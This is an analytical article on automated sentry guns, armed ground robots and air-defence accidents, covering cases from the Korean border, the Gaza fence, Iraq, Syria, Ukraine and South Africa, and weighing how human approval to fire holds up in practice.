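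The military told North Korea each time that the shots were unintentional. It attributed the first two cases to human error. Choi also attributes the May 2025 shot to a soldier but does not explain what the soldier did, so a fault in the gun may have contributed. Recognition software played no reported part in any of the three, and only the 2023 gun was reportedly under remote control.

Sentry turrets would not remove this risk. People still have to load, clean and inspect them, and at least one of the accidental shots came from a gun that soldiers were inspecting. A turret lets its owner keep people away from the gun for longer between inspections, but a remote trigger gives soldiers a second place from which to fire it by mistake.

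### The guns without ammunition

In the first half of 2026, South Korea's 1st Corps, which defends the western front and the northern approaches to Seoul, told soldiers on guard to leave the ammunition belts in boxes next to their K-6s. The rules require the belts to be in the guns. The Korea Times' *Army guards western border without loaded ammunition* (2026) reported the change on 29 July, adding that the Joint Chiefs had reportedly not known about it. The next day, The Korea Times' *Military to inspect front-line Army corps* (2026) repeated a newspaper report that the corps had also unloaded its automatic grenade launchers. It said the corps commander had apparently acted to prevent accidental shots, though the corps gave no reason.

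Leaving the belt off makes the gun much less likely to go off during an inspection, and a stray round into North Korea could start an exchange of fire like the one in 2020. But soldiers have to take the belt out of its box and attach it before they can shoot, and Shin Jong-woo of the Korea Defense and Security Forum questioned whether they could respond immediately in an emergency. On 3 May 2020 they would have had 20 minutes to load before anyone tried to fire, but a surprise attack might leave them less than a minute.

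The defence ministry removed the corps commander from duty on 3 August over the unloaded guns and other controversies, including one about a misidentified American drone, according to a report in the newspaper *Segye Ilbo* (김, 2026, *軍, '실탄 미장착'·'무인기 소동' 논란 1군단장 직무배제*).

After inspecting the front in August, the ministry found units in several corps that had left weapons unloaded without any change to the manual or any official document allowing it. Military officials had wrongly said in July that the other front-line corps still kept their machine guns loaded. Korea JoongAng Daily's *More frontline Army units found guarding border with unloaded weapons* reported in October that the ministry planned to issue warnings to two corps, a division of a third and the Ground Operations Command above them. The ministry couldn't establish when the practice had begun, and it did not plan to discipline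 individuals because so many people had been involved.

The units did this deliberately, under a commander's policy in the 1st Corps and as a practice without written authority in the others. According to local reports cited by The Korea Herald, the Ground Operations Command knew about the 1st Corps' change but did not tell the Joint Chiefs.

South Korea's top command did not know whether its own machine guns were loaded, which anyone standing next to one could have seen. This is probably the most useful part of the South Korean record for judging automated sentries. Armies and manufacturers say that their guns stay in the mode that requires human approval, and outsiders usually have only their word for it. Whether a turret needs approval to fire depends on a software setting, and an inspector would have to know where to find it. An assurance from headquarters is good evidence of the rule,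 but much weaker evidence of how the gun at a particular post is set at a given time.

### Remote guns and a patrol vehicle on the Gaza fence

The Israeli company Rafael completed Sentry Tech, also known as "Sees-Fires", in 2007, and the Israeli army used it along the Gaza border fence. The fence runs close to farmland and towns, and both protesters and armed fighters have come up to it. Its claimed control mode is human in the loop, as with the SGR-A1.

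Boulanin and Verbruggen suggest that guns used in this way are "weaponized autonomous surveillance systems", because the automation is mainly for surveillance. New Lines Magazine's *How Changes in the Israeli Military Led to the Failure*, an essay critical of the army, is less careful and refers to "automated machine-gun nests" and autonomous weapons on the fence. Readers could take this to mean that the guns fired by themselves, but in Boulanin and Verbruggen's description, detection is automatic and a soldier takes the shot.

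In April 2021 the army announced that it would add a vehicle, the Jaguar, a six-wheeled, 1.5-ton robot built by Israel Aerospace Industries. It steers itself over rough ground, recharges at a charging station and can warn people through a loudspeaker. Its machine gun is mounted on a remote weapon station with 400 or 500 rounds, depending on the model of gun. Its cameras can detect a person at 1.2 kilometres by day and 800 metres at night, according to The National Interest's *Israel's Newest High-Tech Border Guard*. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers 800 metres in just under ten minutes, so an operator should usually have some time to look before deciding, though less than with the longer-range cameras on a larger turret.

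The vehicles were supposed to take over routine patrols and reduce the force on the barrier by one battalion. The evidence that they had entered service was an undated photograph published by the armed wing of a small Palestinian group.

Accounts of who fires the Jaguar's gun differ. An Israeli soldier says in a video that whenever a threat appears, someone in the control room "handles the incident". The operator normally selects a target on a touchscreen, and the vehicle adjusts its aim to follow the target. But the defence journalist Arie Egozi, quoted in The National Interest, wrote that pre-programmed scenarios let the vehicle fire autonomously "where necessary".

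The soldier's statement does not contradict this. A person in the control room could handle the incident either by approving each shot or by watching while the vehicle fires and stopping it if something goes wrong. The touchscreen suggests that approval is the normal procedure, and Egozi's wording suggests an exception to it. Neither account specifies which events trigger the exception. This matters because an operator's job is different if they know the vehicle will fire by itself when it comes under attack.

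The National Interest gives a military reason for letting an armed vehicle fire automatically: an enemy may disrupt its radio link to the operator. It also warns that near civilians, software that understands the context poorly would be choosing whom to kill. Both concerns apply at the Gaza fence, sometimes on the same day. Palestinians have regularly protested near the barrier, at times facing lethal force, and militants have fired rifles, mortars and anti-tank missiles at the soldiers guarding it. A gun allowed to fire when the link fails would respond to protests and attacks in the same way unless its sensors could tell them apart.

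The army also planned to use the Jaguar beyond Gaza, with ground troops on reconnaissance, ambushes and attacks. The soldier in the video says it can carry almost any weapon, including equipment for dispersing crowds. The operator's task would change with each role, even if the vehicle and its software stayed the same. In an ambush the operator might expect to shoot whoever appears, but at a protest nearly everyone on the screen would be a civilian.

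### 7 October 2023

Hamas-led attackers disabled some of the remote guns on the Gaza fence at the start of their large attack on 7 October 2023. Page (2025), in *Drones and the Hamas-led Attack of 7 October 2023*, reconstructed the day from video footage, official statements and press reports. Small drones struck observation and communication towers while rockets were flying over the border, and snipers shot at cameras. In some towers the sensors and remotely operated machine guns stopped working. Israeli personnel had noticed unusual activity but could not pass the warning on effectively because communications were damaged.

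It is unclear how many guns stopped working. Page found footage of attacks on five army posts, and drones appear in four of the five. The sample is small, and the attackers may have preferred to film and publish their successes. The footage also misses much of what happened. Page cites visual confirmation of 14 places where attackers broke through the barrier, while Israel counts about 29.

A remote gun is useless once its operator loses either the camera picture or the link to the trigger. A soldier with a rifle in the same tower would have been in more danger, which the designers wanted to avoid, but would not have needed a link to shoot. Carchidi (2023), in *The October 7 Hamas attack*, an analysis for the Middle East Institute, remarks that soldiers could operate the guns from a distance, but attackers could also destroy them from a distance.

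An automatic mode could have kept the guns firing if the link had been the only thing to fail. But Carchidi cites reports that the drones also hit some of the turrets themselves, and an automatic mode could not have kept a wrecked turret firing. It would also have brought back the problem of identifying targets. According to Page, some of the attackers had approached the fence beforehand disguised as farmers, to check whether patrols were nearby. A gun set to spare people who look like farmers would have spared them, while one set to shoot anybody near the fence would have stopped them but endangered real farmers every other day.

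Human observers also had trouble with identification. Carchidi reports early indications that the attackers' movements along the border would not have immediately made the soldiers watching the screens suspicious. A human in the loop can ask questions that are beyond the software's capabilities, but only if something on the screen prompts them.

In Carchidi's view, the cameras, sensors and communications could all do what they were designed to do, and the attackers found ways around them. He blames the planners for relying too heavily on the equipment and not providing backups. The essay in New Lines Magazine also criticizes the lack of backups but is much harsher about the barrier, which it calls a "flimsy vanity project". It cites an Israeli colonel, Yehuda Vach, who warned in an army journal in 2019 that the fence gave people a false sense of safety.

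Carchidi argues that this was not a case of software misreading an unfamiliar scene, and nothing he cites suggests it was. But he understates the equipment's failure. A border gun is there for the first minutes of an attack, so it has to keep working through them. If a small drone can disable it, either the designers had not prepared for drones or the army had accepted the risk. Both are human decisions, as he says, but either way the gun does not do its job. He was also writing just over two weeks after the attack, when much of the evidence was early press reports and footage that Hamas had released.

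There were few soldiers nearby to make up for the loss. Carchidi calls the border's staffing "minimal" and says this was because the army had given priority to the West Bank. The New Lines essay reports that three battalions left the Gaza border for the West Bank a few days before the attack. It is hard to say how far the guns and sensors encouraged these decisions. According to Carchidi, the army believed that its equipment allowed it to keep fewer people on the border, but he leaves open whether it trusted the equipment too much or mainly needed the troops elsewhere.

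The Jaguar was also meant to replace soldiers with machines. Freeing a battalion spares soldiers much tedious and dangerous work on the hundreds of days when nothing happens, but it makes sense only if they can get back to the fence quickly when the machines stop working. On 7 October, according to the New Lines essay, the army took until late in the day to organise a counterattack, and some soldiers travelled south in carpools and commandeered school buses.

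## Armed ground robots in combat and in army trials

Armed ground robots depend on a radio link as much as the remote guns on the Gaza fence did, and they also have to cross rough ground on battery power. The United States and Russia each sent armed robots to a war before 2020 and got little use from them. Ukraine now uses armed robots regularly, but most accounts of how well they fight come from the units that operate them or the companies that sell them.

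### SWORDS in Iraq

In the summer of 2007 the US Army shipped three armed robots, called SWORDS, to Iraq. Each was a small tracked bomb-disposal robot that its maker, Foster-Miller, had fitted with an M249 light machine gun, which a soldier controlled through a terminal. The following April, the magazine Popular Mechanics reported that the army had pulled the robots off the battlefield almost immediately because a gun had moved when it wasn't supposed to. Other writers embellished the story. A jokey piece in The Register, *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008), said the robots had apparently tried to aim at American troops.

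All this came from one remark by Kevin Fahey, the army official in charge of ground combat programmes, after an audience member at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh asked him what had happened to SWORDS. The blog post *Is it really an issue of "being taken out of context"?* (opswarfare, 2008) reproduces a clarification that Popular Mechanics later published. Fahey had given no dates, so the movement could have happened before or after the robots reached Iraq.

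The army had not withdrawn the robots either. Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) reports that Fahey said SWORDS was still deployed. Foster-Miller's spokesperson, Cynthia Black, called the story an urban legend, but she also listed three movements that nobody had commanded. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another. In the third, testers left a robot running on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours, until its motor overheated and shut down, and the robot slid backwards. Black said all three happened before the robot passed its safety certification in 2006.

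Stew Magnuson, a reporter for *National Defense* who covered the same conference, gives a less reassuring account in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*. He quotes Fahey as saying that the turret had moved without a command and "everybody lost confidence in it", although the gun had never fired by itself. Nearly a decade later, in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, Magnuson wrote that the chassis had moved, during a demonstration for senior officers shortly before deployment. If so, this probably happened after certification, whereas Black said all the faults came before it. The sources disagree on which part moved and when, but the maker admits that its robots moved without a command, and none of these reports describes an unintended shot.

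Commanders in Iraq put the SWORDS robots in fixed positions and weighed them down with sandbags. A Foster-Miller executive asked why the army didn't "just put it on a tripod". *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010) quotes an army statement that a division had used SWORDS for surveillance and guard duty but had not used the gun in combat. The army authorised the purchase of 80 more but never bought them. SWORDS therefore provides no evidence of how well an armed robot fights. It does show that some hazards remain even when a person must fire the gun, because a loose wire can still turn a loaded weapon towards people nearby.

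### The Uran-9 in Syria

Russia's Uran-9 is the size of a small tank and carries a 30-millimetre cannon, machine guns and missiles. Russian forces tested it in Syria, and in April 2018 A. P. Anisimov, a researcher at a defence ministry institute, presented the results at a conference in St Petersburg. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) reports that the designers intended operators to control it from up to 3 kilometres away, but among low-rise buildings in Syria they could control it from only 300 to 500 metres.

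The operators lost control of the vehicle 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Neither Bendett nor Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* reports how many hours the trials lasted, which we would need to calculate a failure rate, or whether anyone was jamming the signal. Shay points out that concrete, stone and steel severely weaken the radio signals that ground robots use, so the buildings alone may have caused many of the losses of control.

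The sensors and gun also performed poorly. The cameras could detect and identify targets only within 2 kilometres. An optical device meant to find enemy sights failed to do so and often raised false alarms over objects on the ground and in the air. The cannon had six firing delays and one complete failure. The Uran-9 had to stop before it could shoot because its gun and sensors were not stabilised. Bendett notes an earlier sign of this problem in a publicity video, which showed the vehicle firing its cannon only when stationary, on an open range with few obstacles. The wheels and suspension often needed repairs in the field.

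Anisimov worked for the buyer, which had good reason to want an honest assessment, though Bendett still adds the caution "if true". Overt Defense's *Russia's Killer UGV "Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks"* (2019) quotes a second, similarly critical report, attributed to the British arms company BAE Systems, which says the Uran-9 had "limited autonomous capabilities" when it lost the signal and limited ability to find and engage enemies without human help. That report, which a Spanish analyst had posted on Twitter, may rest on the same Russian findings. Russia still adopted the vehicle in January 2019 (Keller, 2019, *Russia's Robot Tank Sucks, But Its Military Is Adopting It Anyway*).

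Anisimov predicted that robots would be unable to fight effectively for another 10 to 15 years. He recommended using them from fixed positions or for single attacks, with repair crews nearby and always alongside other forces. The prediction now looks too pessimistic, but Ukraine uses its robots roughly as he recommended.

### The Droid TW 12.7

The Droid TW 12.7, made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid, is a tracked vehicle armed with an M2 Browning heavy machine gun, which has the same calibre as the Super aEgis II's gun. Spetstechnoexport's *Droid TW-12.7*, an arms exporter's product page, lists a firing range of 1 kilometre, a top speed of 7 kilometres an hour and a working radius of 5 kilometres from the control station. The operator can aim by hand or with the help of software. The basic model uses a radio link, and buyers can add a mobile-network or satellite connection.

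The robot costs $26,000 to $29,000 and carries 300 rounds, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*. Its M2 Browning fires roughly 500 rounds a minute, so the ammunition lasts a little over half a minute of continuous fire. A Ukrainian spokesperson said there is "never enough" battery charge or ammunition.

DevDroid has also added software that looks for targets, though the operator still fires the gun. Litnarovych reported in *No Hiding for Russian Troops as Ukrainian Ground Drones Gain AI Vision* in January 2026 that the system uses three cameras to help operators identify targets faster and more accurately. This is the company's description, and it comes without test results.

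### Forty-five days at a crossroads

The Droid TW is best known for defending a position for 45 days in place of infantry. In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), a spokesperson for Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps says that a single robot stopped every attempted breakthrough at a key intersection without any Ukrainian deaths. Its operator was about 10 kilometres away, twice the radius in the exporter's data, so the unit may have used a satellite link or a relay.

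Drones found the targets by watching the area continuously, detecting movement and sending the information back in real time. Once somebody had confirmed a threat, the operator received a signal and opened fire. The spokesperson did not explain who confirmed the threats or how. The robot's own cameras may have helped with aiming, but the episode does not show that a ground robot can find and identify attackers by itself.

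Most of the accounts come from one man, Mykola Zinkevych, call sign "Makar", who commands the NC13 company that operated the robot. He told the story in an interview with DevDroid, which Khomenko's *Ukraine's Gun-Wielding Robot Holds Frontline Solo for Over a Month* and Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* both drew on. His corps then released a video, which the military news agency ArmyInform covered in *Our terminator* (2025). Zinkevych gave further details in Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought*.

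| Account | When the defence took place | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Khomenko; Defence Leaders | Before 15 November 2025 | Drove to one crossroads each morning and left each evening |
| ArmyInform | Before 24 December 2025 | Stayed on combat duty for 45 consecutive days |
| Business Insider | December 2025 | Served at several positions, with maintenance every two days |
| Washington Technology | Summer 2025 | Defended one key intersection |

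The company was created in September 2025, and reports of the defence appeared on 15 November. A 45-day mission that had ended by then must have started by the beginning of October. Early autumn is therefore the best fit for the mission, unless the same soldiers began it before their company formally existed. The corps probably released the video in December.

The differences in the robot's schedule matter more. Maintenance took four hours every two days, then two hours once the unit had bought spare batteries. On that schedule the robot was away 4 to 8% of the time. If it left every evening, either someone or something else guarded the crossroads at night or the crossroads was unguarded. Drones could have kept watch, but then the robot replaced the infantry only during the day.

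The video shows the robot firing from a tree line, which confirms that it worked. The target is off camera, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian ground robot takes over trench duty* notes that the unit did not reveal the location. The unit, its corps and the maker are the only sources for the length of the mission, the number of Russian attacks and the robot's part in stopping them. The report that no Ukrainians died at the position is plausible because none were stationed there.

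Zinkevych said the robot's main task was to hit and suppress the enemy. Suppressive fire keeps people from advancing and is often aimed at a place where they might be, so the operator does not have to identify each person first. This still requires confidence that no civilians are there. Olena Kryzhanivska, the analyst whom Washington Technology credits with first reporting the operation, says children and elderly people still live in areas where Ukrainian forces fight, which is one reason she gives for having humans decide whether to shoot.

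### Orders and losses

Ukraine is buying ground robots in large numbers, most of them for carrying supplies and the wounded. In April 2026 the defence minister announced plans to contract 25,000 in the first half of the year, more than twice the total for 2025, according to News Anyway, which does not report how many would be armed. The manufacturer Tencore, which built more than 2,000 robots for the army in 2025, expected demand for about 40,000 in 2026, of which 10 to 15% would be armed. DroneXL (2026), summarising a BBC report, calculates this as 4,000 to 6,000 armed robots. This is a seller's forecast, so it may well exceed what the army orders and receives.

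Mission counts are also hard to interpret because they don't show how many robots arrived. Ukrainian forces reported more than 9,000 ground robot missions in March 2026, all of them deliveries or evacuations. One Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions the robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, attributes these failures to Russian drones and rough terrain.

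If one trip in five succeeds, only about one robot in 25 would complete two trips in a row. Yet the Lowy Institute also mentions one cargo robot that made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, so conditions clearly vary widely. The officer's figure is one person's estimate for the worst conditions. It also combines robots that Russian drones destroyed with robots that got stuck, and it leaves out how often jamming cut the link.

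Some of the losses probably happen because the robots are hard to drive. A Ukrainian official told Washington Technology that a ground robot meets far more obstacles than a flying drone, and that drone pilots can't simply switch to operating one. Recruits from civilian jobs may need six weeks of training. Zinkevych will not send a soldier to retrieve a broken robot, so his unit recovers it with other robots when possible. His brigade also tests manufacturers' robots on a 6 or 7 kilometre route, with the operator in a distant bunker, and has them fire after crossing uneven ground. This is a much more useful test than the open field in the Uran-9 video.

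Sources conflict on whether robots have fought each other in combat. In March 2026 DevDroid's head, Yuriy Poritsky, said that Russian and Ukrainian robots had already done so with no people at the scene. Two months later, Kryzhanivska was still expecting the first such encounter. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026) is sceptical about replacing soldiers with robots, because Ukraine still needs infantry to clear and hold towns after small groups of Russians get in.

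### Surrendering to a robot

In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its robots. We Are The Mighty repeats a version in which flying drones and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines blew up the entrance to a bunker. When a second robot approached, two survivors held up a piece of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gives a different account for the same brigade, region and month, in which a robot fired a rocket and broadcast a demand to surrender, and 17 Russians came out with their hands up.

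These may be two separate events or two accounts of the same one. Each source describes its event as the first of its kind, and the Lowy Institute makes the same claim about three soldiers who surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman in January 2026. The defence minister has claimed that more than 100 soldiers surrendered over that winter "thanks to Ukrainian unmanned systems", a category that includes flying drones.

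In April 2026 President Zelensky told weapons manufacturers on their annual holiday that ground robots and drones had taken a Russian position without infantry and that its defenders had surrendered, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ukraine's all-robot land attack captures Russian position in historic first* (2026). Experts interviewed for The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) called the statement mainly a PR move. DroneXL (2026) found neither independent verification of it nor anything in the public record that contradicted it. What the brigade had reported nine months earlier makes the event plausible, but also suggests that it may not have been the first such capture.

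An operator could understand the cardboard sign, which software trained to recognise raised arms would not have. This matters because the law protects people who surrender, however they make it clear. An operator can also wait to see whether the surrender is real, because only the robot, which costs less than $30,000, is within reach of a grenade. But a robot can't search or guard prisoners. In the Inquirer's account, a drone led the 17 men to Ukrainian soldiers, who took them prisoner.

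### Turrets that find and follow the target

The Bullfrog turret, made by the American company Allen Control Systems, is more automated. It detects, identifies and tracks targets by itself, then prompts an operator for approval to fire. It weighs about 136 kilograms, carries an M240 machine gun and has an effective range of 800 metres. The US Marine Corps has given the company a $6.2 million prototype contract to add Bullfrog to a vehicle-mounted system that shoots down drones, according to TechSpot.

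Automation makes sense for that job because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 800 metres in 29 seconds, and several may arrive together. The operator has far more time when the target is a person on foot, but the turret can aim at either, and the company's footage shows it switching from targets in the air to targets on the ground.

The company confirmed that Bullfrog can identify and target people, but said that "robust software protections" prevent it from engaging them without human oversight. If those protections are only software, then only a setting or a piece of code stops the turret from firing by itself, as with the Super aEgis II. The company has an interest in reassuring buyers, and it did not explain in its statement who could change the software.

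TechSpot argues that the operator's final button press means little when software has already chosen and tracked the target. This is a fair worry when drones are approaching and the operator has only seconds to decide. It is less convincing when the target is a person in the open, provided the operator uses the available time and can see more than the box the software has drawn. Approval also covers more than one bullet, since a one-second burst at 850 rounds a minute fires about 14.

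The US Army awarded the company a separate $1.5 million contract in October 2025. Roaten's *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles* reports that the army would study how to fit the turret to five types of vehicle and choose at least two. The company's chief executive said a large live test with soldiers of the 1st Cavalry would follow in October 2026. That test is about shooting down drones, so it would not show how well Bullfrog distinguishes one person from another. TechSpot writes that the army and navy are already deploying Bullfrog, but a contract to fit and test a turret doesn't mean that soldiers rely on it in combat.

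DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has concentrated on the driving. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes an exercise at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in which the agency sent four uncrewed vehicles across a training range. An operator received satellite images and a tip about a simulated enemy, then sent the vehicles to look for it. One scouted ahead while the rest waited, then others moved up to support it. One fired a simulated rocket at a target about 275 metres away, and the last vehicle came over a ridge to assess the result.

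Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said that all the movement and detection was autonomous but that the vehicles "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger". DARPA claims that, after five years of development, they drive off-road at least as fast as a human driver could. That would be a large improvement on the Uran-9, which was hard to control beyond 500 metres. The exercise is weak evidence about target recognition, because the operator already knew there was an enemy to find and the published description gives no figures for missed targets or false alarms. DARPA planned further tests with serving soldiers.

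### When the link drops

A robot with no automation stops when an enemy jams its radio link or a building blocks the signal. Its gun no longer protects anyone, and the enemy can destroy or capture it. An army that relies more on such robots in place of soldiers loses more each time this happens, so designers have a strong reason to let the robot do something useful by itself.

| System | What happens without a link |
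|---|---|
| SWORDS | It should not fire, since its maker said it could not shoot without orders |
| Uran-9 | It can do little by itself, according to the document attributed to BAE |
| Droid TW 12.7 | DevDroid was still developing an automatic return to base in March 2026 |
| Bullfrog | It should not fire at people, if the approval rule has no exceptions |
| DARPA's vehicles | They could keep driving and detecting, but should not fire |

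For SWORDS, Bullfrog and DARPA's vehicles, this is an inference from the rule that a person must order or approve the shot, not a published description of how they behave when they lose the signal. Losing the signal may be less of a problem for Bullfrog, because an operator riding in the same vehicle could use a cable.

Armies can also make the link harder to break. Ukrainian crews combine Starlink satellites with backup radios and airborne relays. But satellites can add a delay. Shay calculated in 2010 that a signal relayed through a high-altitude satellite takes about half a second to reach the operator and return, and a robot at walking pace moves almost half a metre in that time. Starlink's delay is far shorter because its satellites orbit much lower.

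Driving home is the easiest task to automate and the least controversial, but a mistake could still be dangerous because the robot would arrive among its own side's soldiers with a loaded gun. DroneXL reports that DevDroid wants a future robot to drive to a chosen place, fire if enemy soldiers advance and return after a set time, with no human in the loop. DroneXL describes Ukraine's present rule as an ethical and legal choice and "not a technical ceiling", but the Ukrainian officer it quotes also gives a technical reason, which is that robots can misidentify people or attack civilians.

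Jamming makes that risk worse. At the crossroads, drones found the attackers and people confirmed the threat before the operator fired. A robot that lost its link would probably lose that information too, and would have to choose targets using only its own cameras, which are close to the ground. The enemy could choose when this happened by switching on a jammer.

Many interruptions are also short. In Syria, 17 of the Uran-9's 19 recorded losses of control lasted no more than a minute, and in each of those cases the robot could have held its fire until its operator regained control. The other two lasted up to an hour and a half. To hold a position with a robot through a gap that long, an army has to let it fire by itself or keep soldiers close enough to take over.

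## Investigated accidents with automated guns and missiles

Armies have published little about how sentry guns and ground robots fail, but accident records for air-defence weapons are much fuller. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on 28 air-defence systems used by at least 60 states, traces today's ship-defence guns to the 1970s, when navies decided that their existing weapons reacted too slowly to low-flying missiles. Many of these guns have both automatic and manual modes, and several can fire about six seconds after detecting a target.

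When an air-defence weapon hits the wrong target, it tends to kill allied aircrew or civilians aboard an airliner, and governments come under pressure to explain the accident. Near misses seldom get the same attention. The larger systems also record sensor data and the crew's actions at their consoles, which investigators can compare with people's memories.

A sentry gun has much in common with these weapons, including an operator who has to trust a screen, so the accidents are a good guide to how crews, controls and communications fail. But they probably make automatic recognition look easier than it would be at a border fence, because the targets are very different. A ballistic missile falls steeply at several times the speed of sound, and hardly anything else in the sky does, whereas a soldier and a shepherd walk at the same speed and are equally warm. Friendly aircraft also carry identification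 friend or foe (IFF), a radio device that answers a coded challenge, while villagers carry no equivalent. Sentry operators do usually have more time to decide.

### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun, an Oerlikon Mark V with two 35-millimetre barrels, killed nine soldiers and injured 15 others during an exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The South African Government's *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* records that the exercise involved eight such guns and that another battery had fired all eight successfully two days earlier.

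The day after the accident, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) reported that a "wildly swinging computerised" gun had sprayed hundreds of shells and emptied two 250-round magazines. Three days later, the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that the burst had lasted an eighth of a second and came immediately after technicians finished repairing the gun, according to *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007).

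These accounts can't both be right. This type of gun fires about 18 rounds a second from its two barrels, so it would take nearly half a minute to fire 500 rounds and could fire only two or three in an eighth of a second. The government also says each magazine holds 137 rounds, not 250. Two or three rounds might have caused the 24 casualties, because the shells were explosive and the guns stood only 20 metres apart.

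In January 2008 a board of inquiry led by a retired general blamed a mechanical failure where the lever that switches the gun between hand and motor drive meets the mechanism that turns it, as Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota*. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reports that this inquiry and a police investigation both ruled out negligence and a software fault. A failure there explains how the barrels could swing towards the neighbouring guns better than it explains why they were firing. The military was investigating its own equipment, but the police reached the same conclusion, and the claim that a computer fault was to blame was based on first-day reporting.

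The army stopped firing all its 35-millimetre anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause, according to a parliamentary reply on the People's Assembly website. Like the SWORDS robot with the loose wire, a border turret also has a motor that can swing a loaded gun towards its own side. Keeping people out of the gun's full turning circle would reduce this hazard, unlike better target recognition, but technicians sometimes have to go inside the circle.

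### Two Patriot shootings in Iraq

The Patriot is an American air-defence system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s that was meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where very little else flies and a delay could have led to the destruction of a city. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where aircraft also fly. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks the army adopted the mode without considering this difference.

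According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March 2003. The pilot and navigator died. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as Patriot's own. The battery's newly trained operators had less than a minute to decide and were monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal (2004). They fired when the aircraft was 25 kilometres away.

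FlightGlobal also describes the battery as operating in "autonomous mode", meaning that it was working apart from the rest of the air-defence network, though its operators still made the decision to fire. The report links this mode to the battery's communications equipment.

The two governments explained the accident differently. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to a failure of the Tornado's IFF and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" without negligence. The British board agreed that the IFF had failed, apparently without the aircrew knowing. A ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, also attributes the accident to the wide criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN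 Wikibase Occurrence # 55403* adds Patriot's rules of engagement, firing doctrine and crew training to the causes the board identified. The British explanation is more convincing, because an IFF failure leaves an aircraft unidentified but doesn't make it look like a missile. The software classified the Tornado as one because its criteria were wide enough for a returning jet to meet.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. According to Hawley, they kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the crews to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode,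 so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile turned on its seeker, searched for a ballistic missile and instead hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

Because of the precaution, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. The same could happen with a sentry turret such as the Super aEgis II. Entering its password normally only unlocks the gun, but if someone had left the turret in an automatic mode, that might be the last thing a person does before it fires.

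An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair because the board judged the officer with hindsight and both crews had done what the army trained them to do. Hawley has a stake in the question, since he had warned the army about exactly this use of automation in a 1992 paper. He says a technical specialist on the investigating team later told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened". That makes it harder to blame the shootings on one officer's lapse.

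The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole war. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board judged eight of these engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so it shot down roughly one for every 20,000 flights, but two of the 11 targets it engaged were friendly. An army that quotes only one of these figures gives a misleading picture of Patriot's reliability.

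The board found three shortfalls. Military IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises before the war. Air-defence systems did not share data as planners had assumed, which left some batteries largely isolated. The army had also trained operators to trust largely automatic software that suited heavy missile attacks, although most of what flew over Iraq was friendly. The board recommended giving operators more control. It also warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Its full report is classified.

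Giving operators more control helps only if they know when to use it. A general described their job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, regardless of the rules. He wants crews to practice on difficult cases so that they learn when they can trust the system. The army has since taught operators to question the software's classifications and added oversight of the decision to fire. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

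### A Phalanx and a cloud of chaff

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships have used since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. *Meaning-less Human Control* notes that some campaigners against autonomous weapons have treated it as unproblematic. It usually fires at missiles over open sea, where a mistake is less likely to hit someone.

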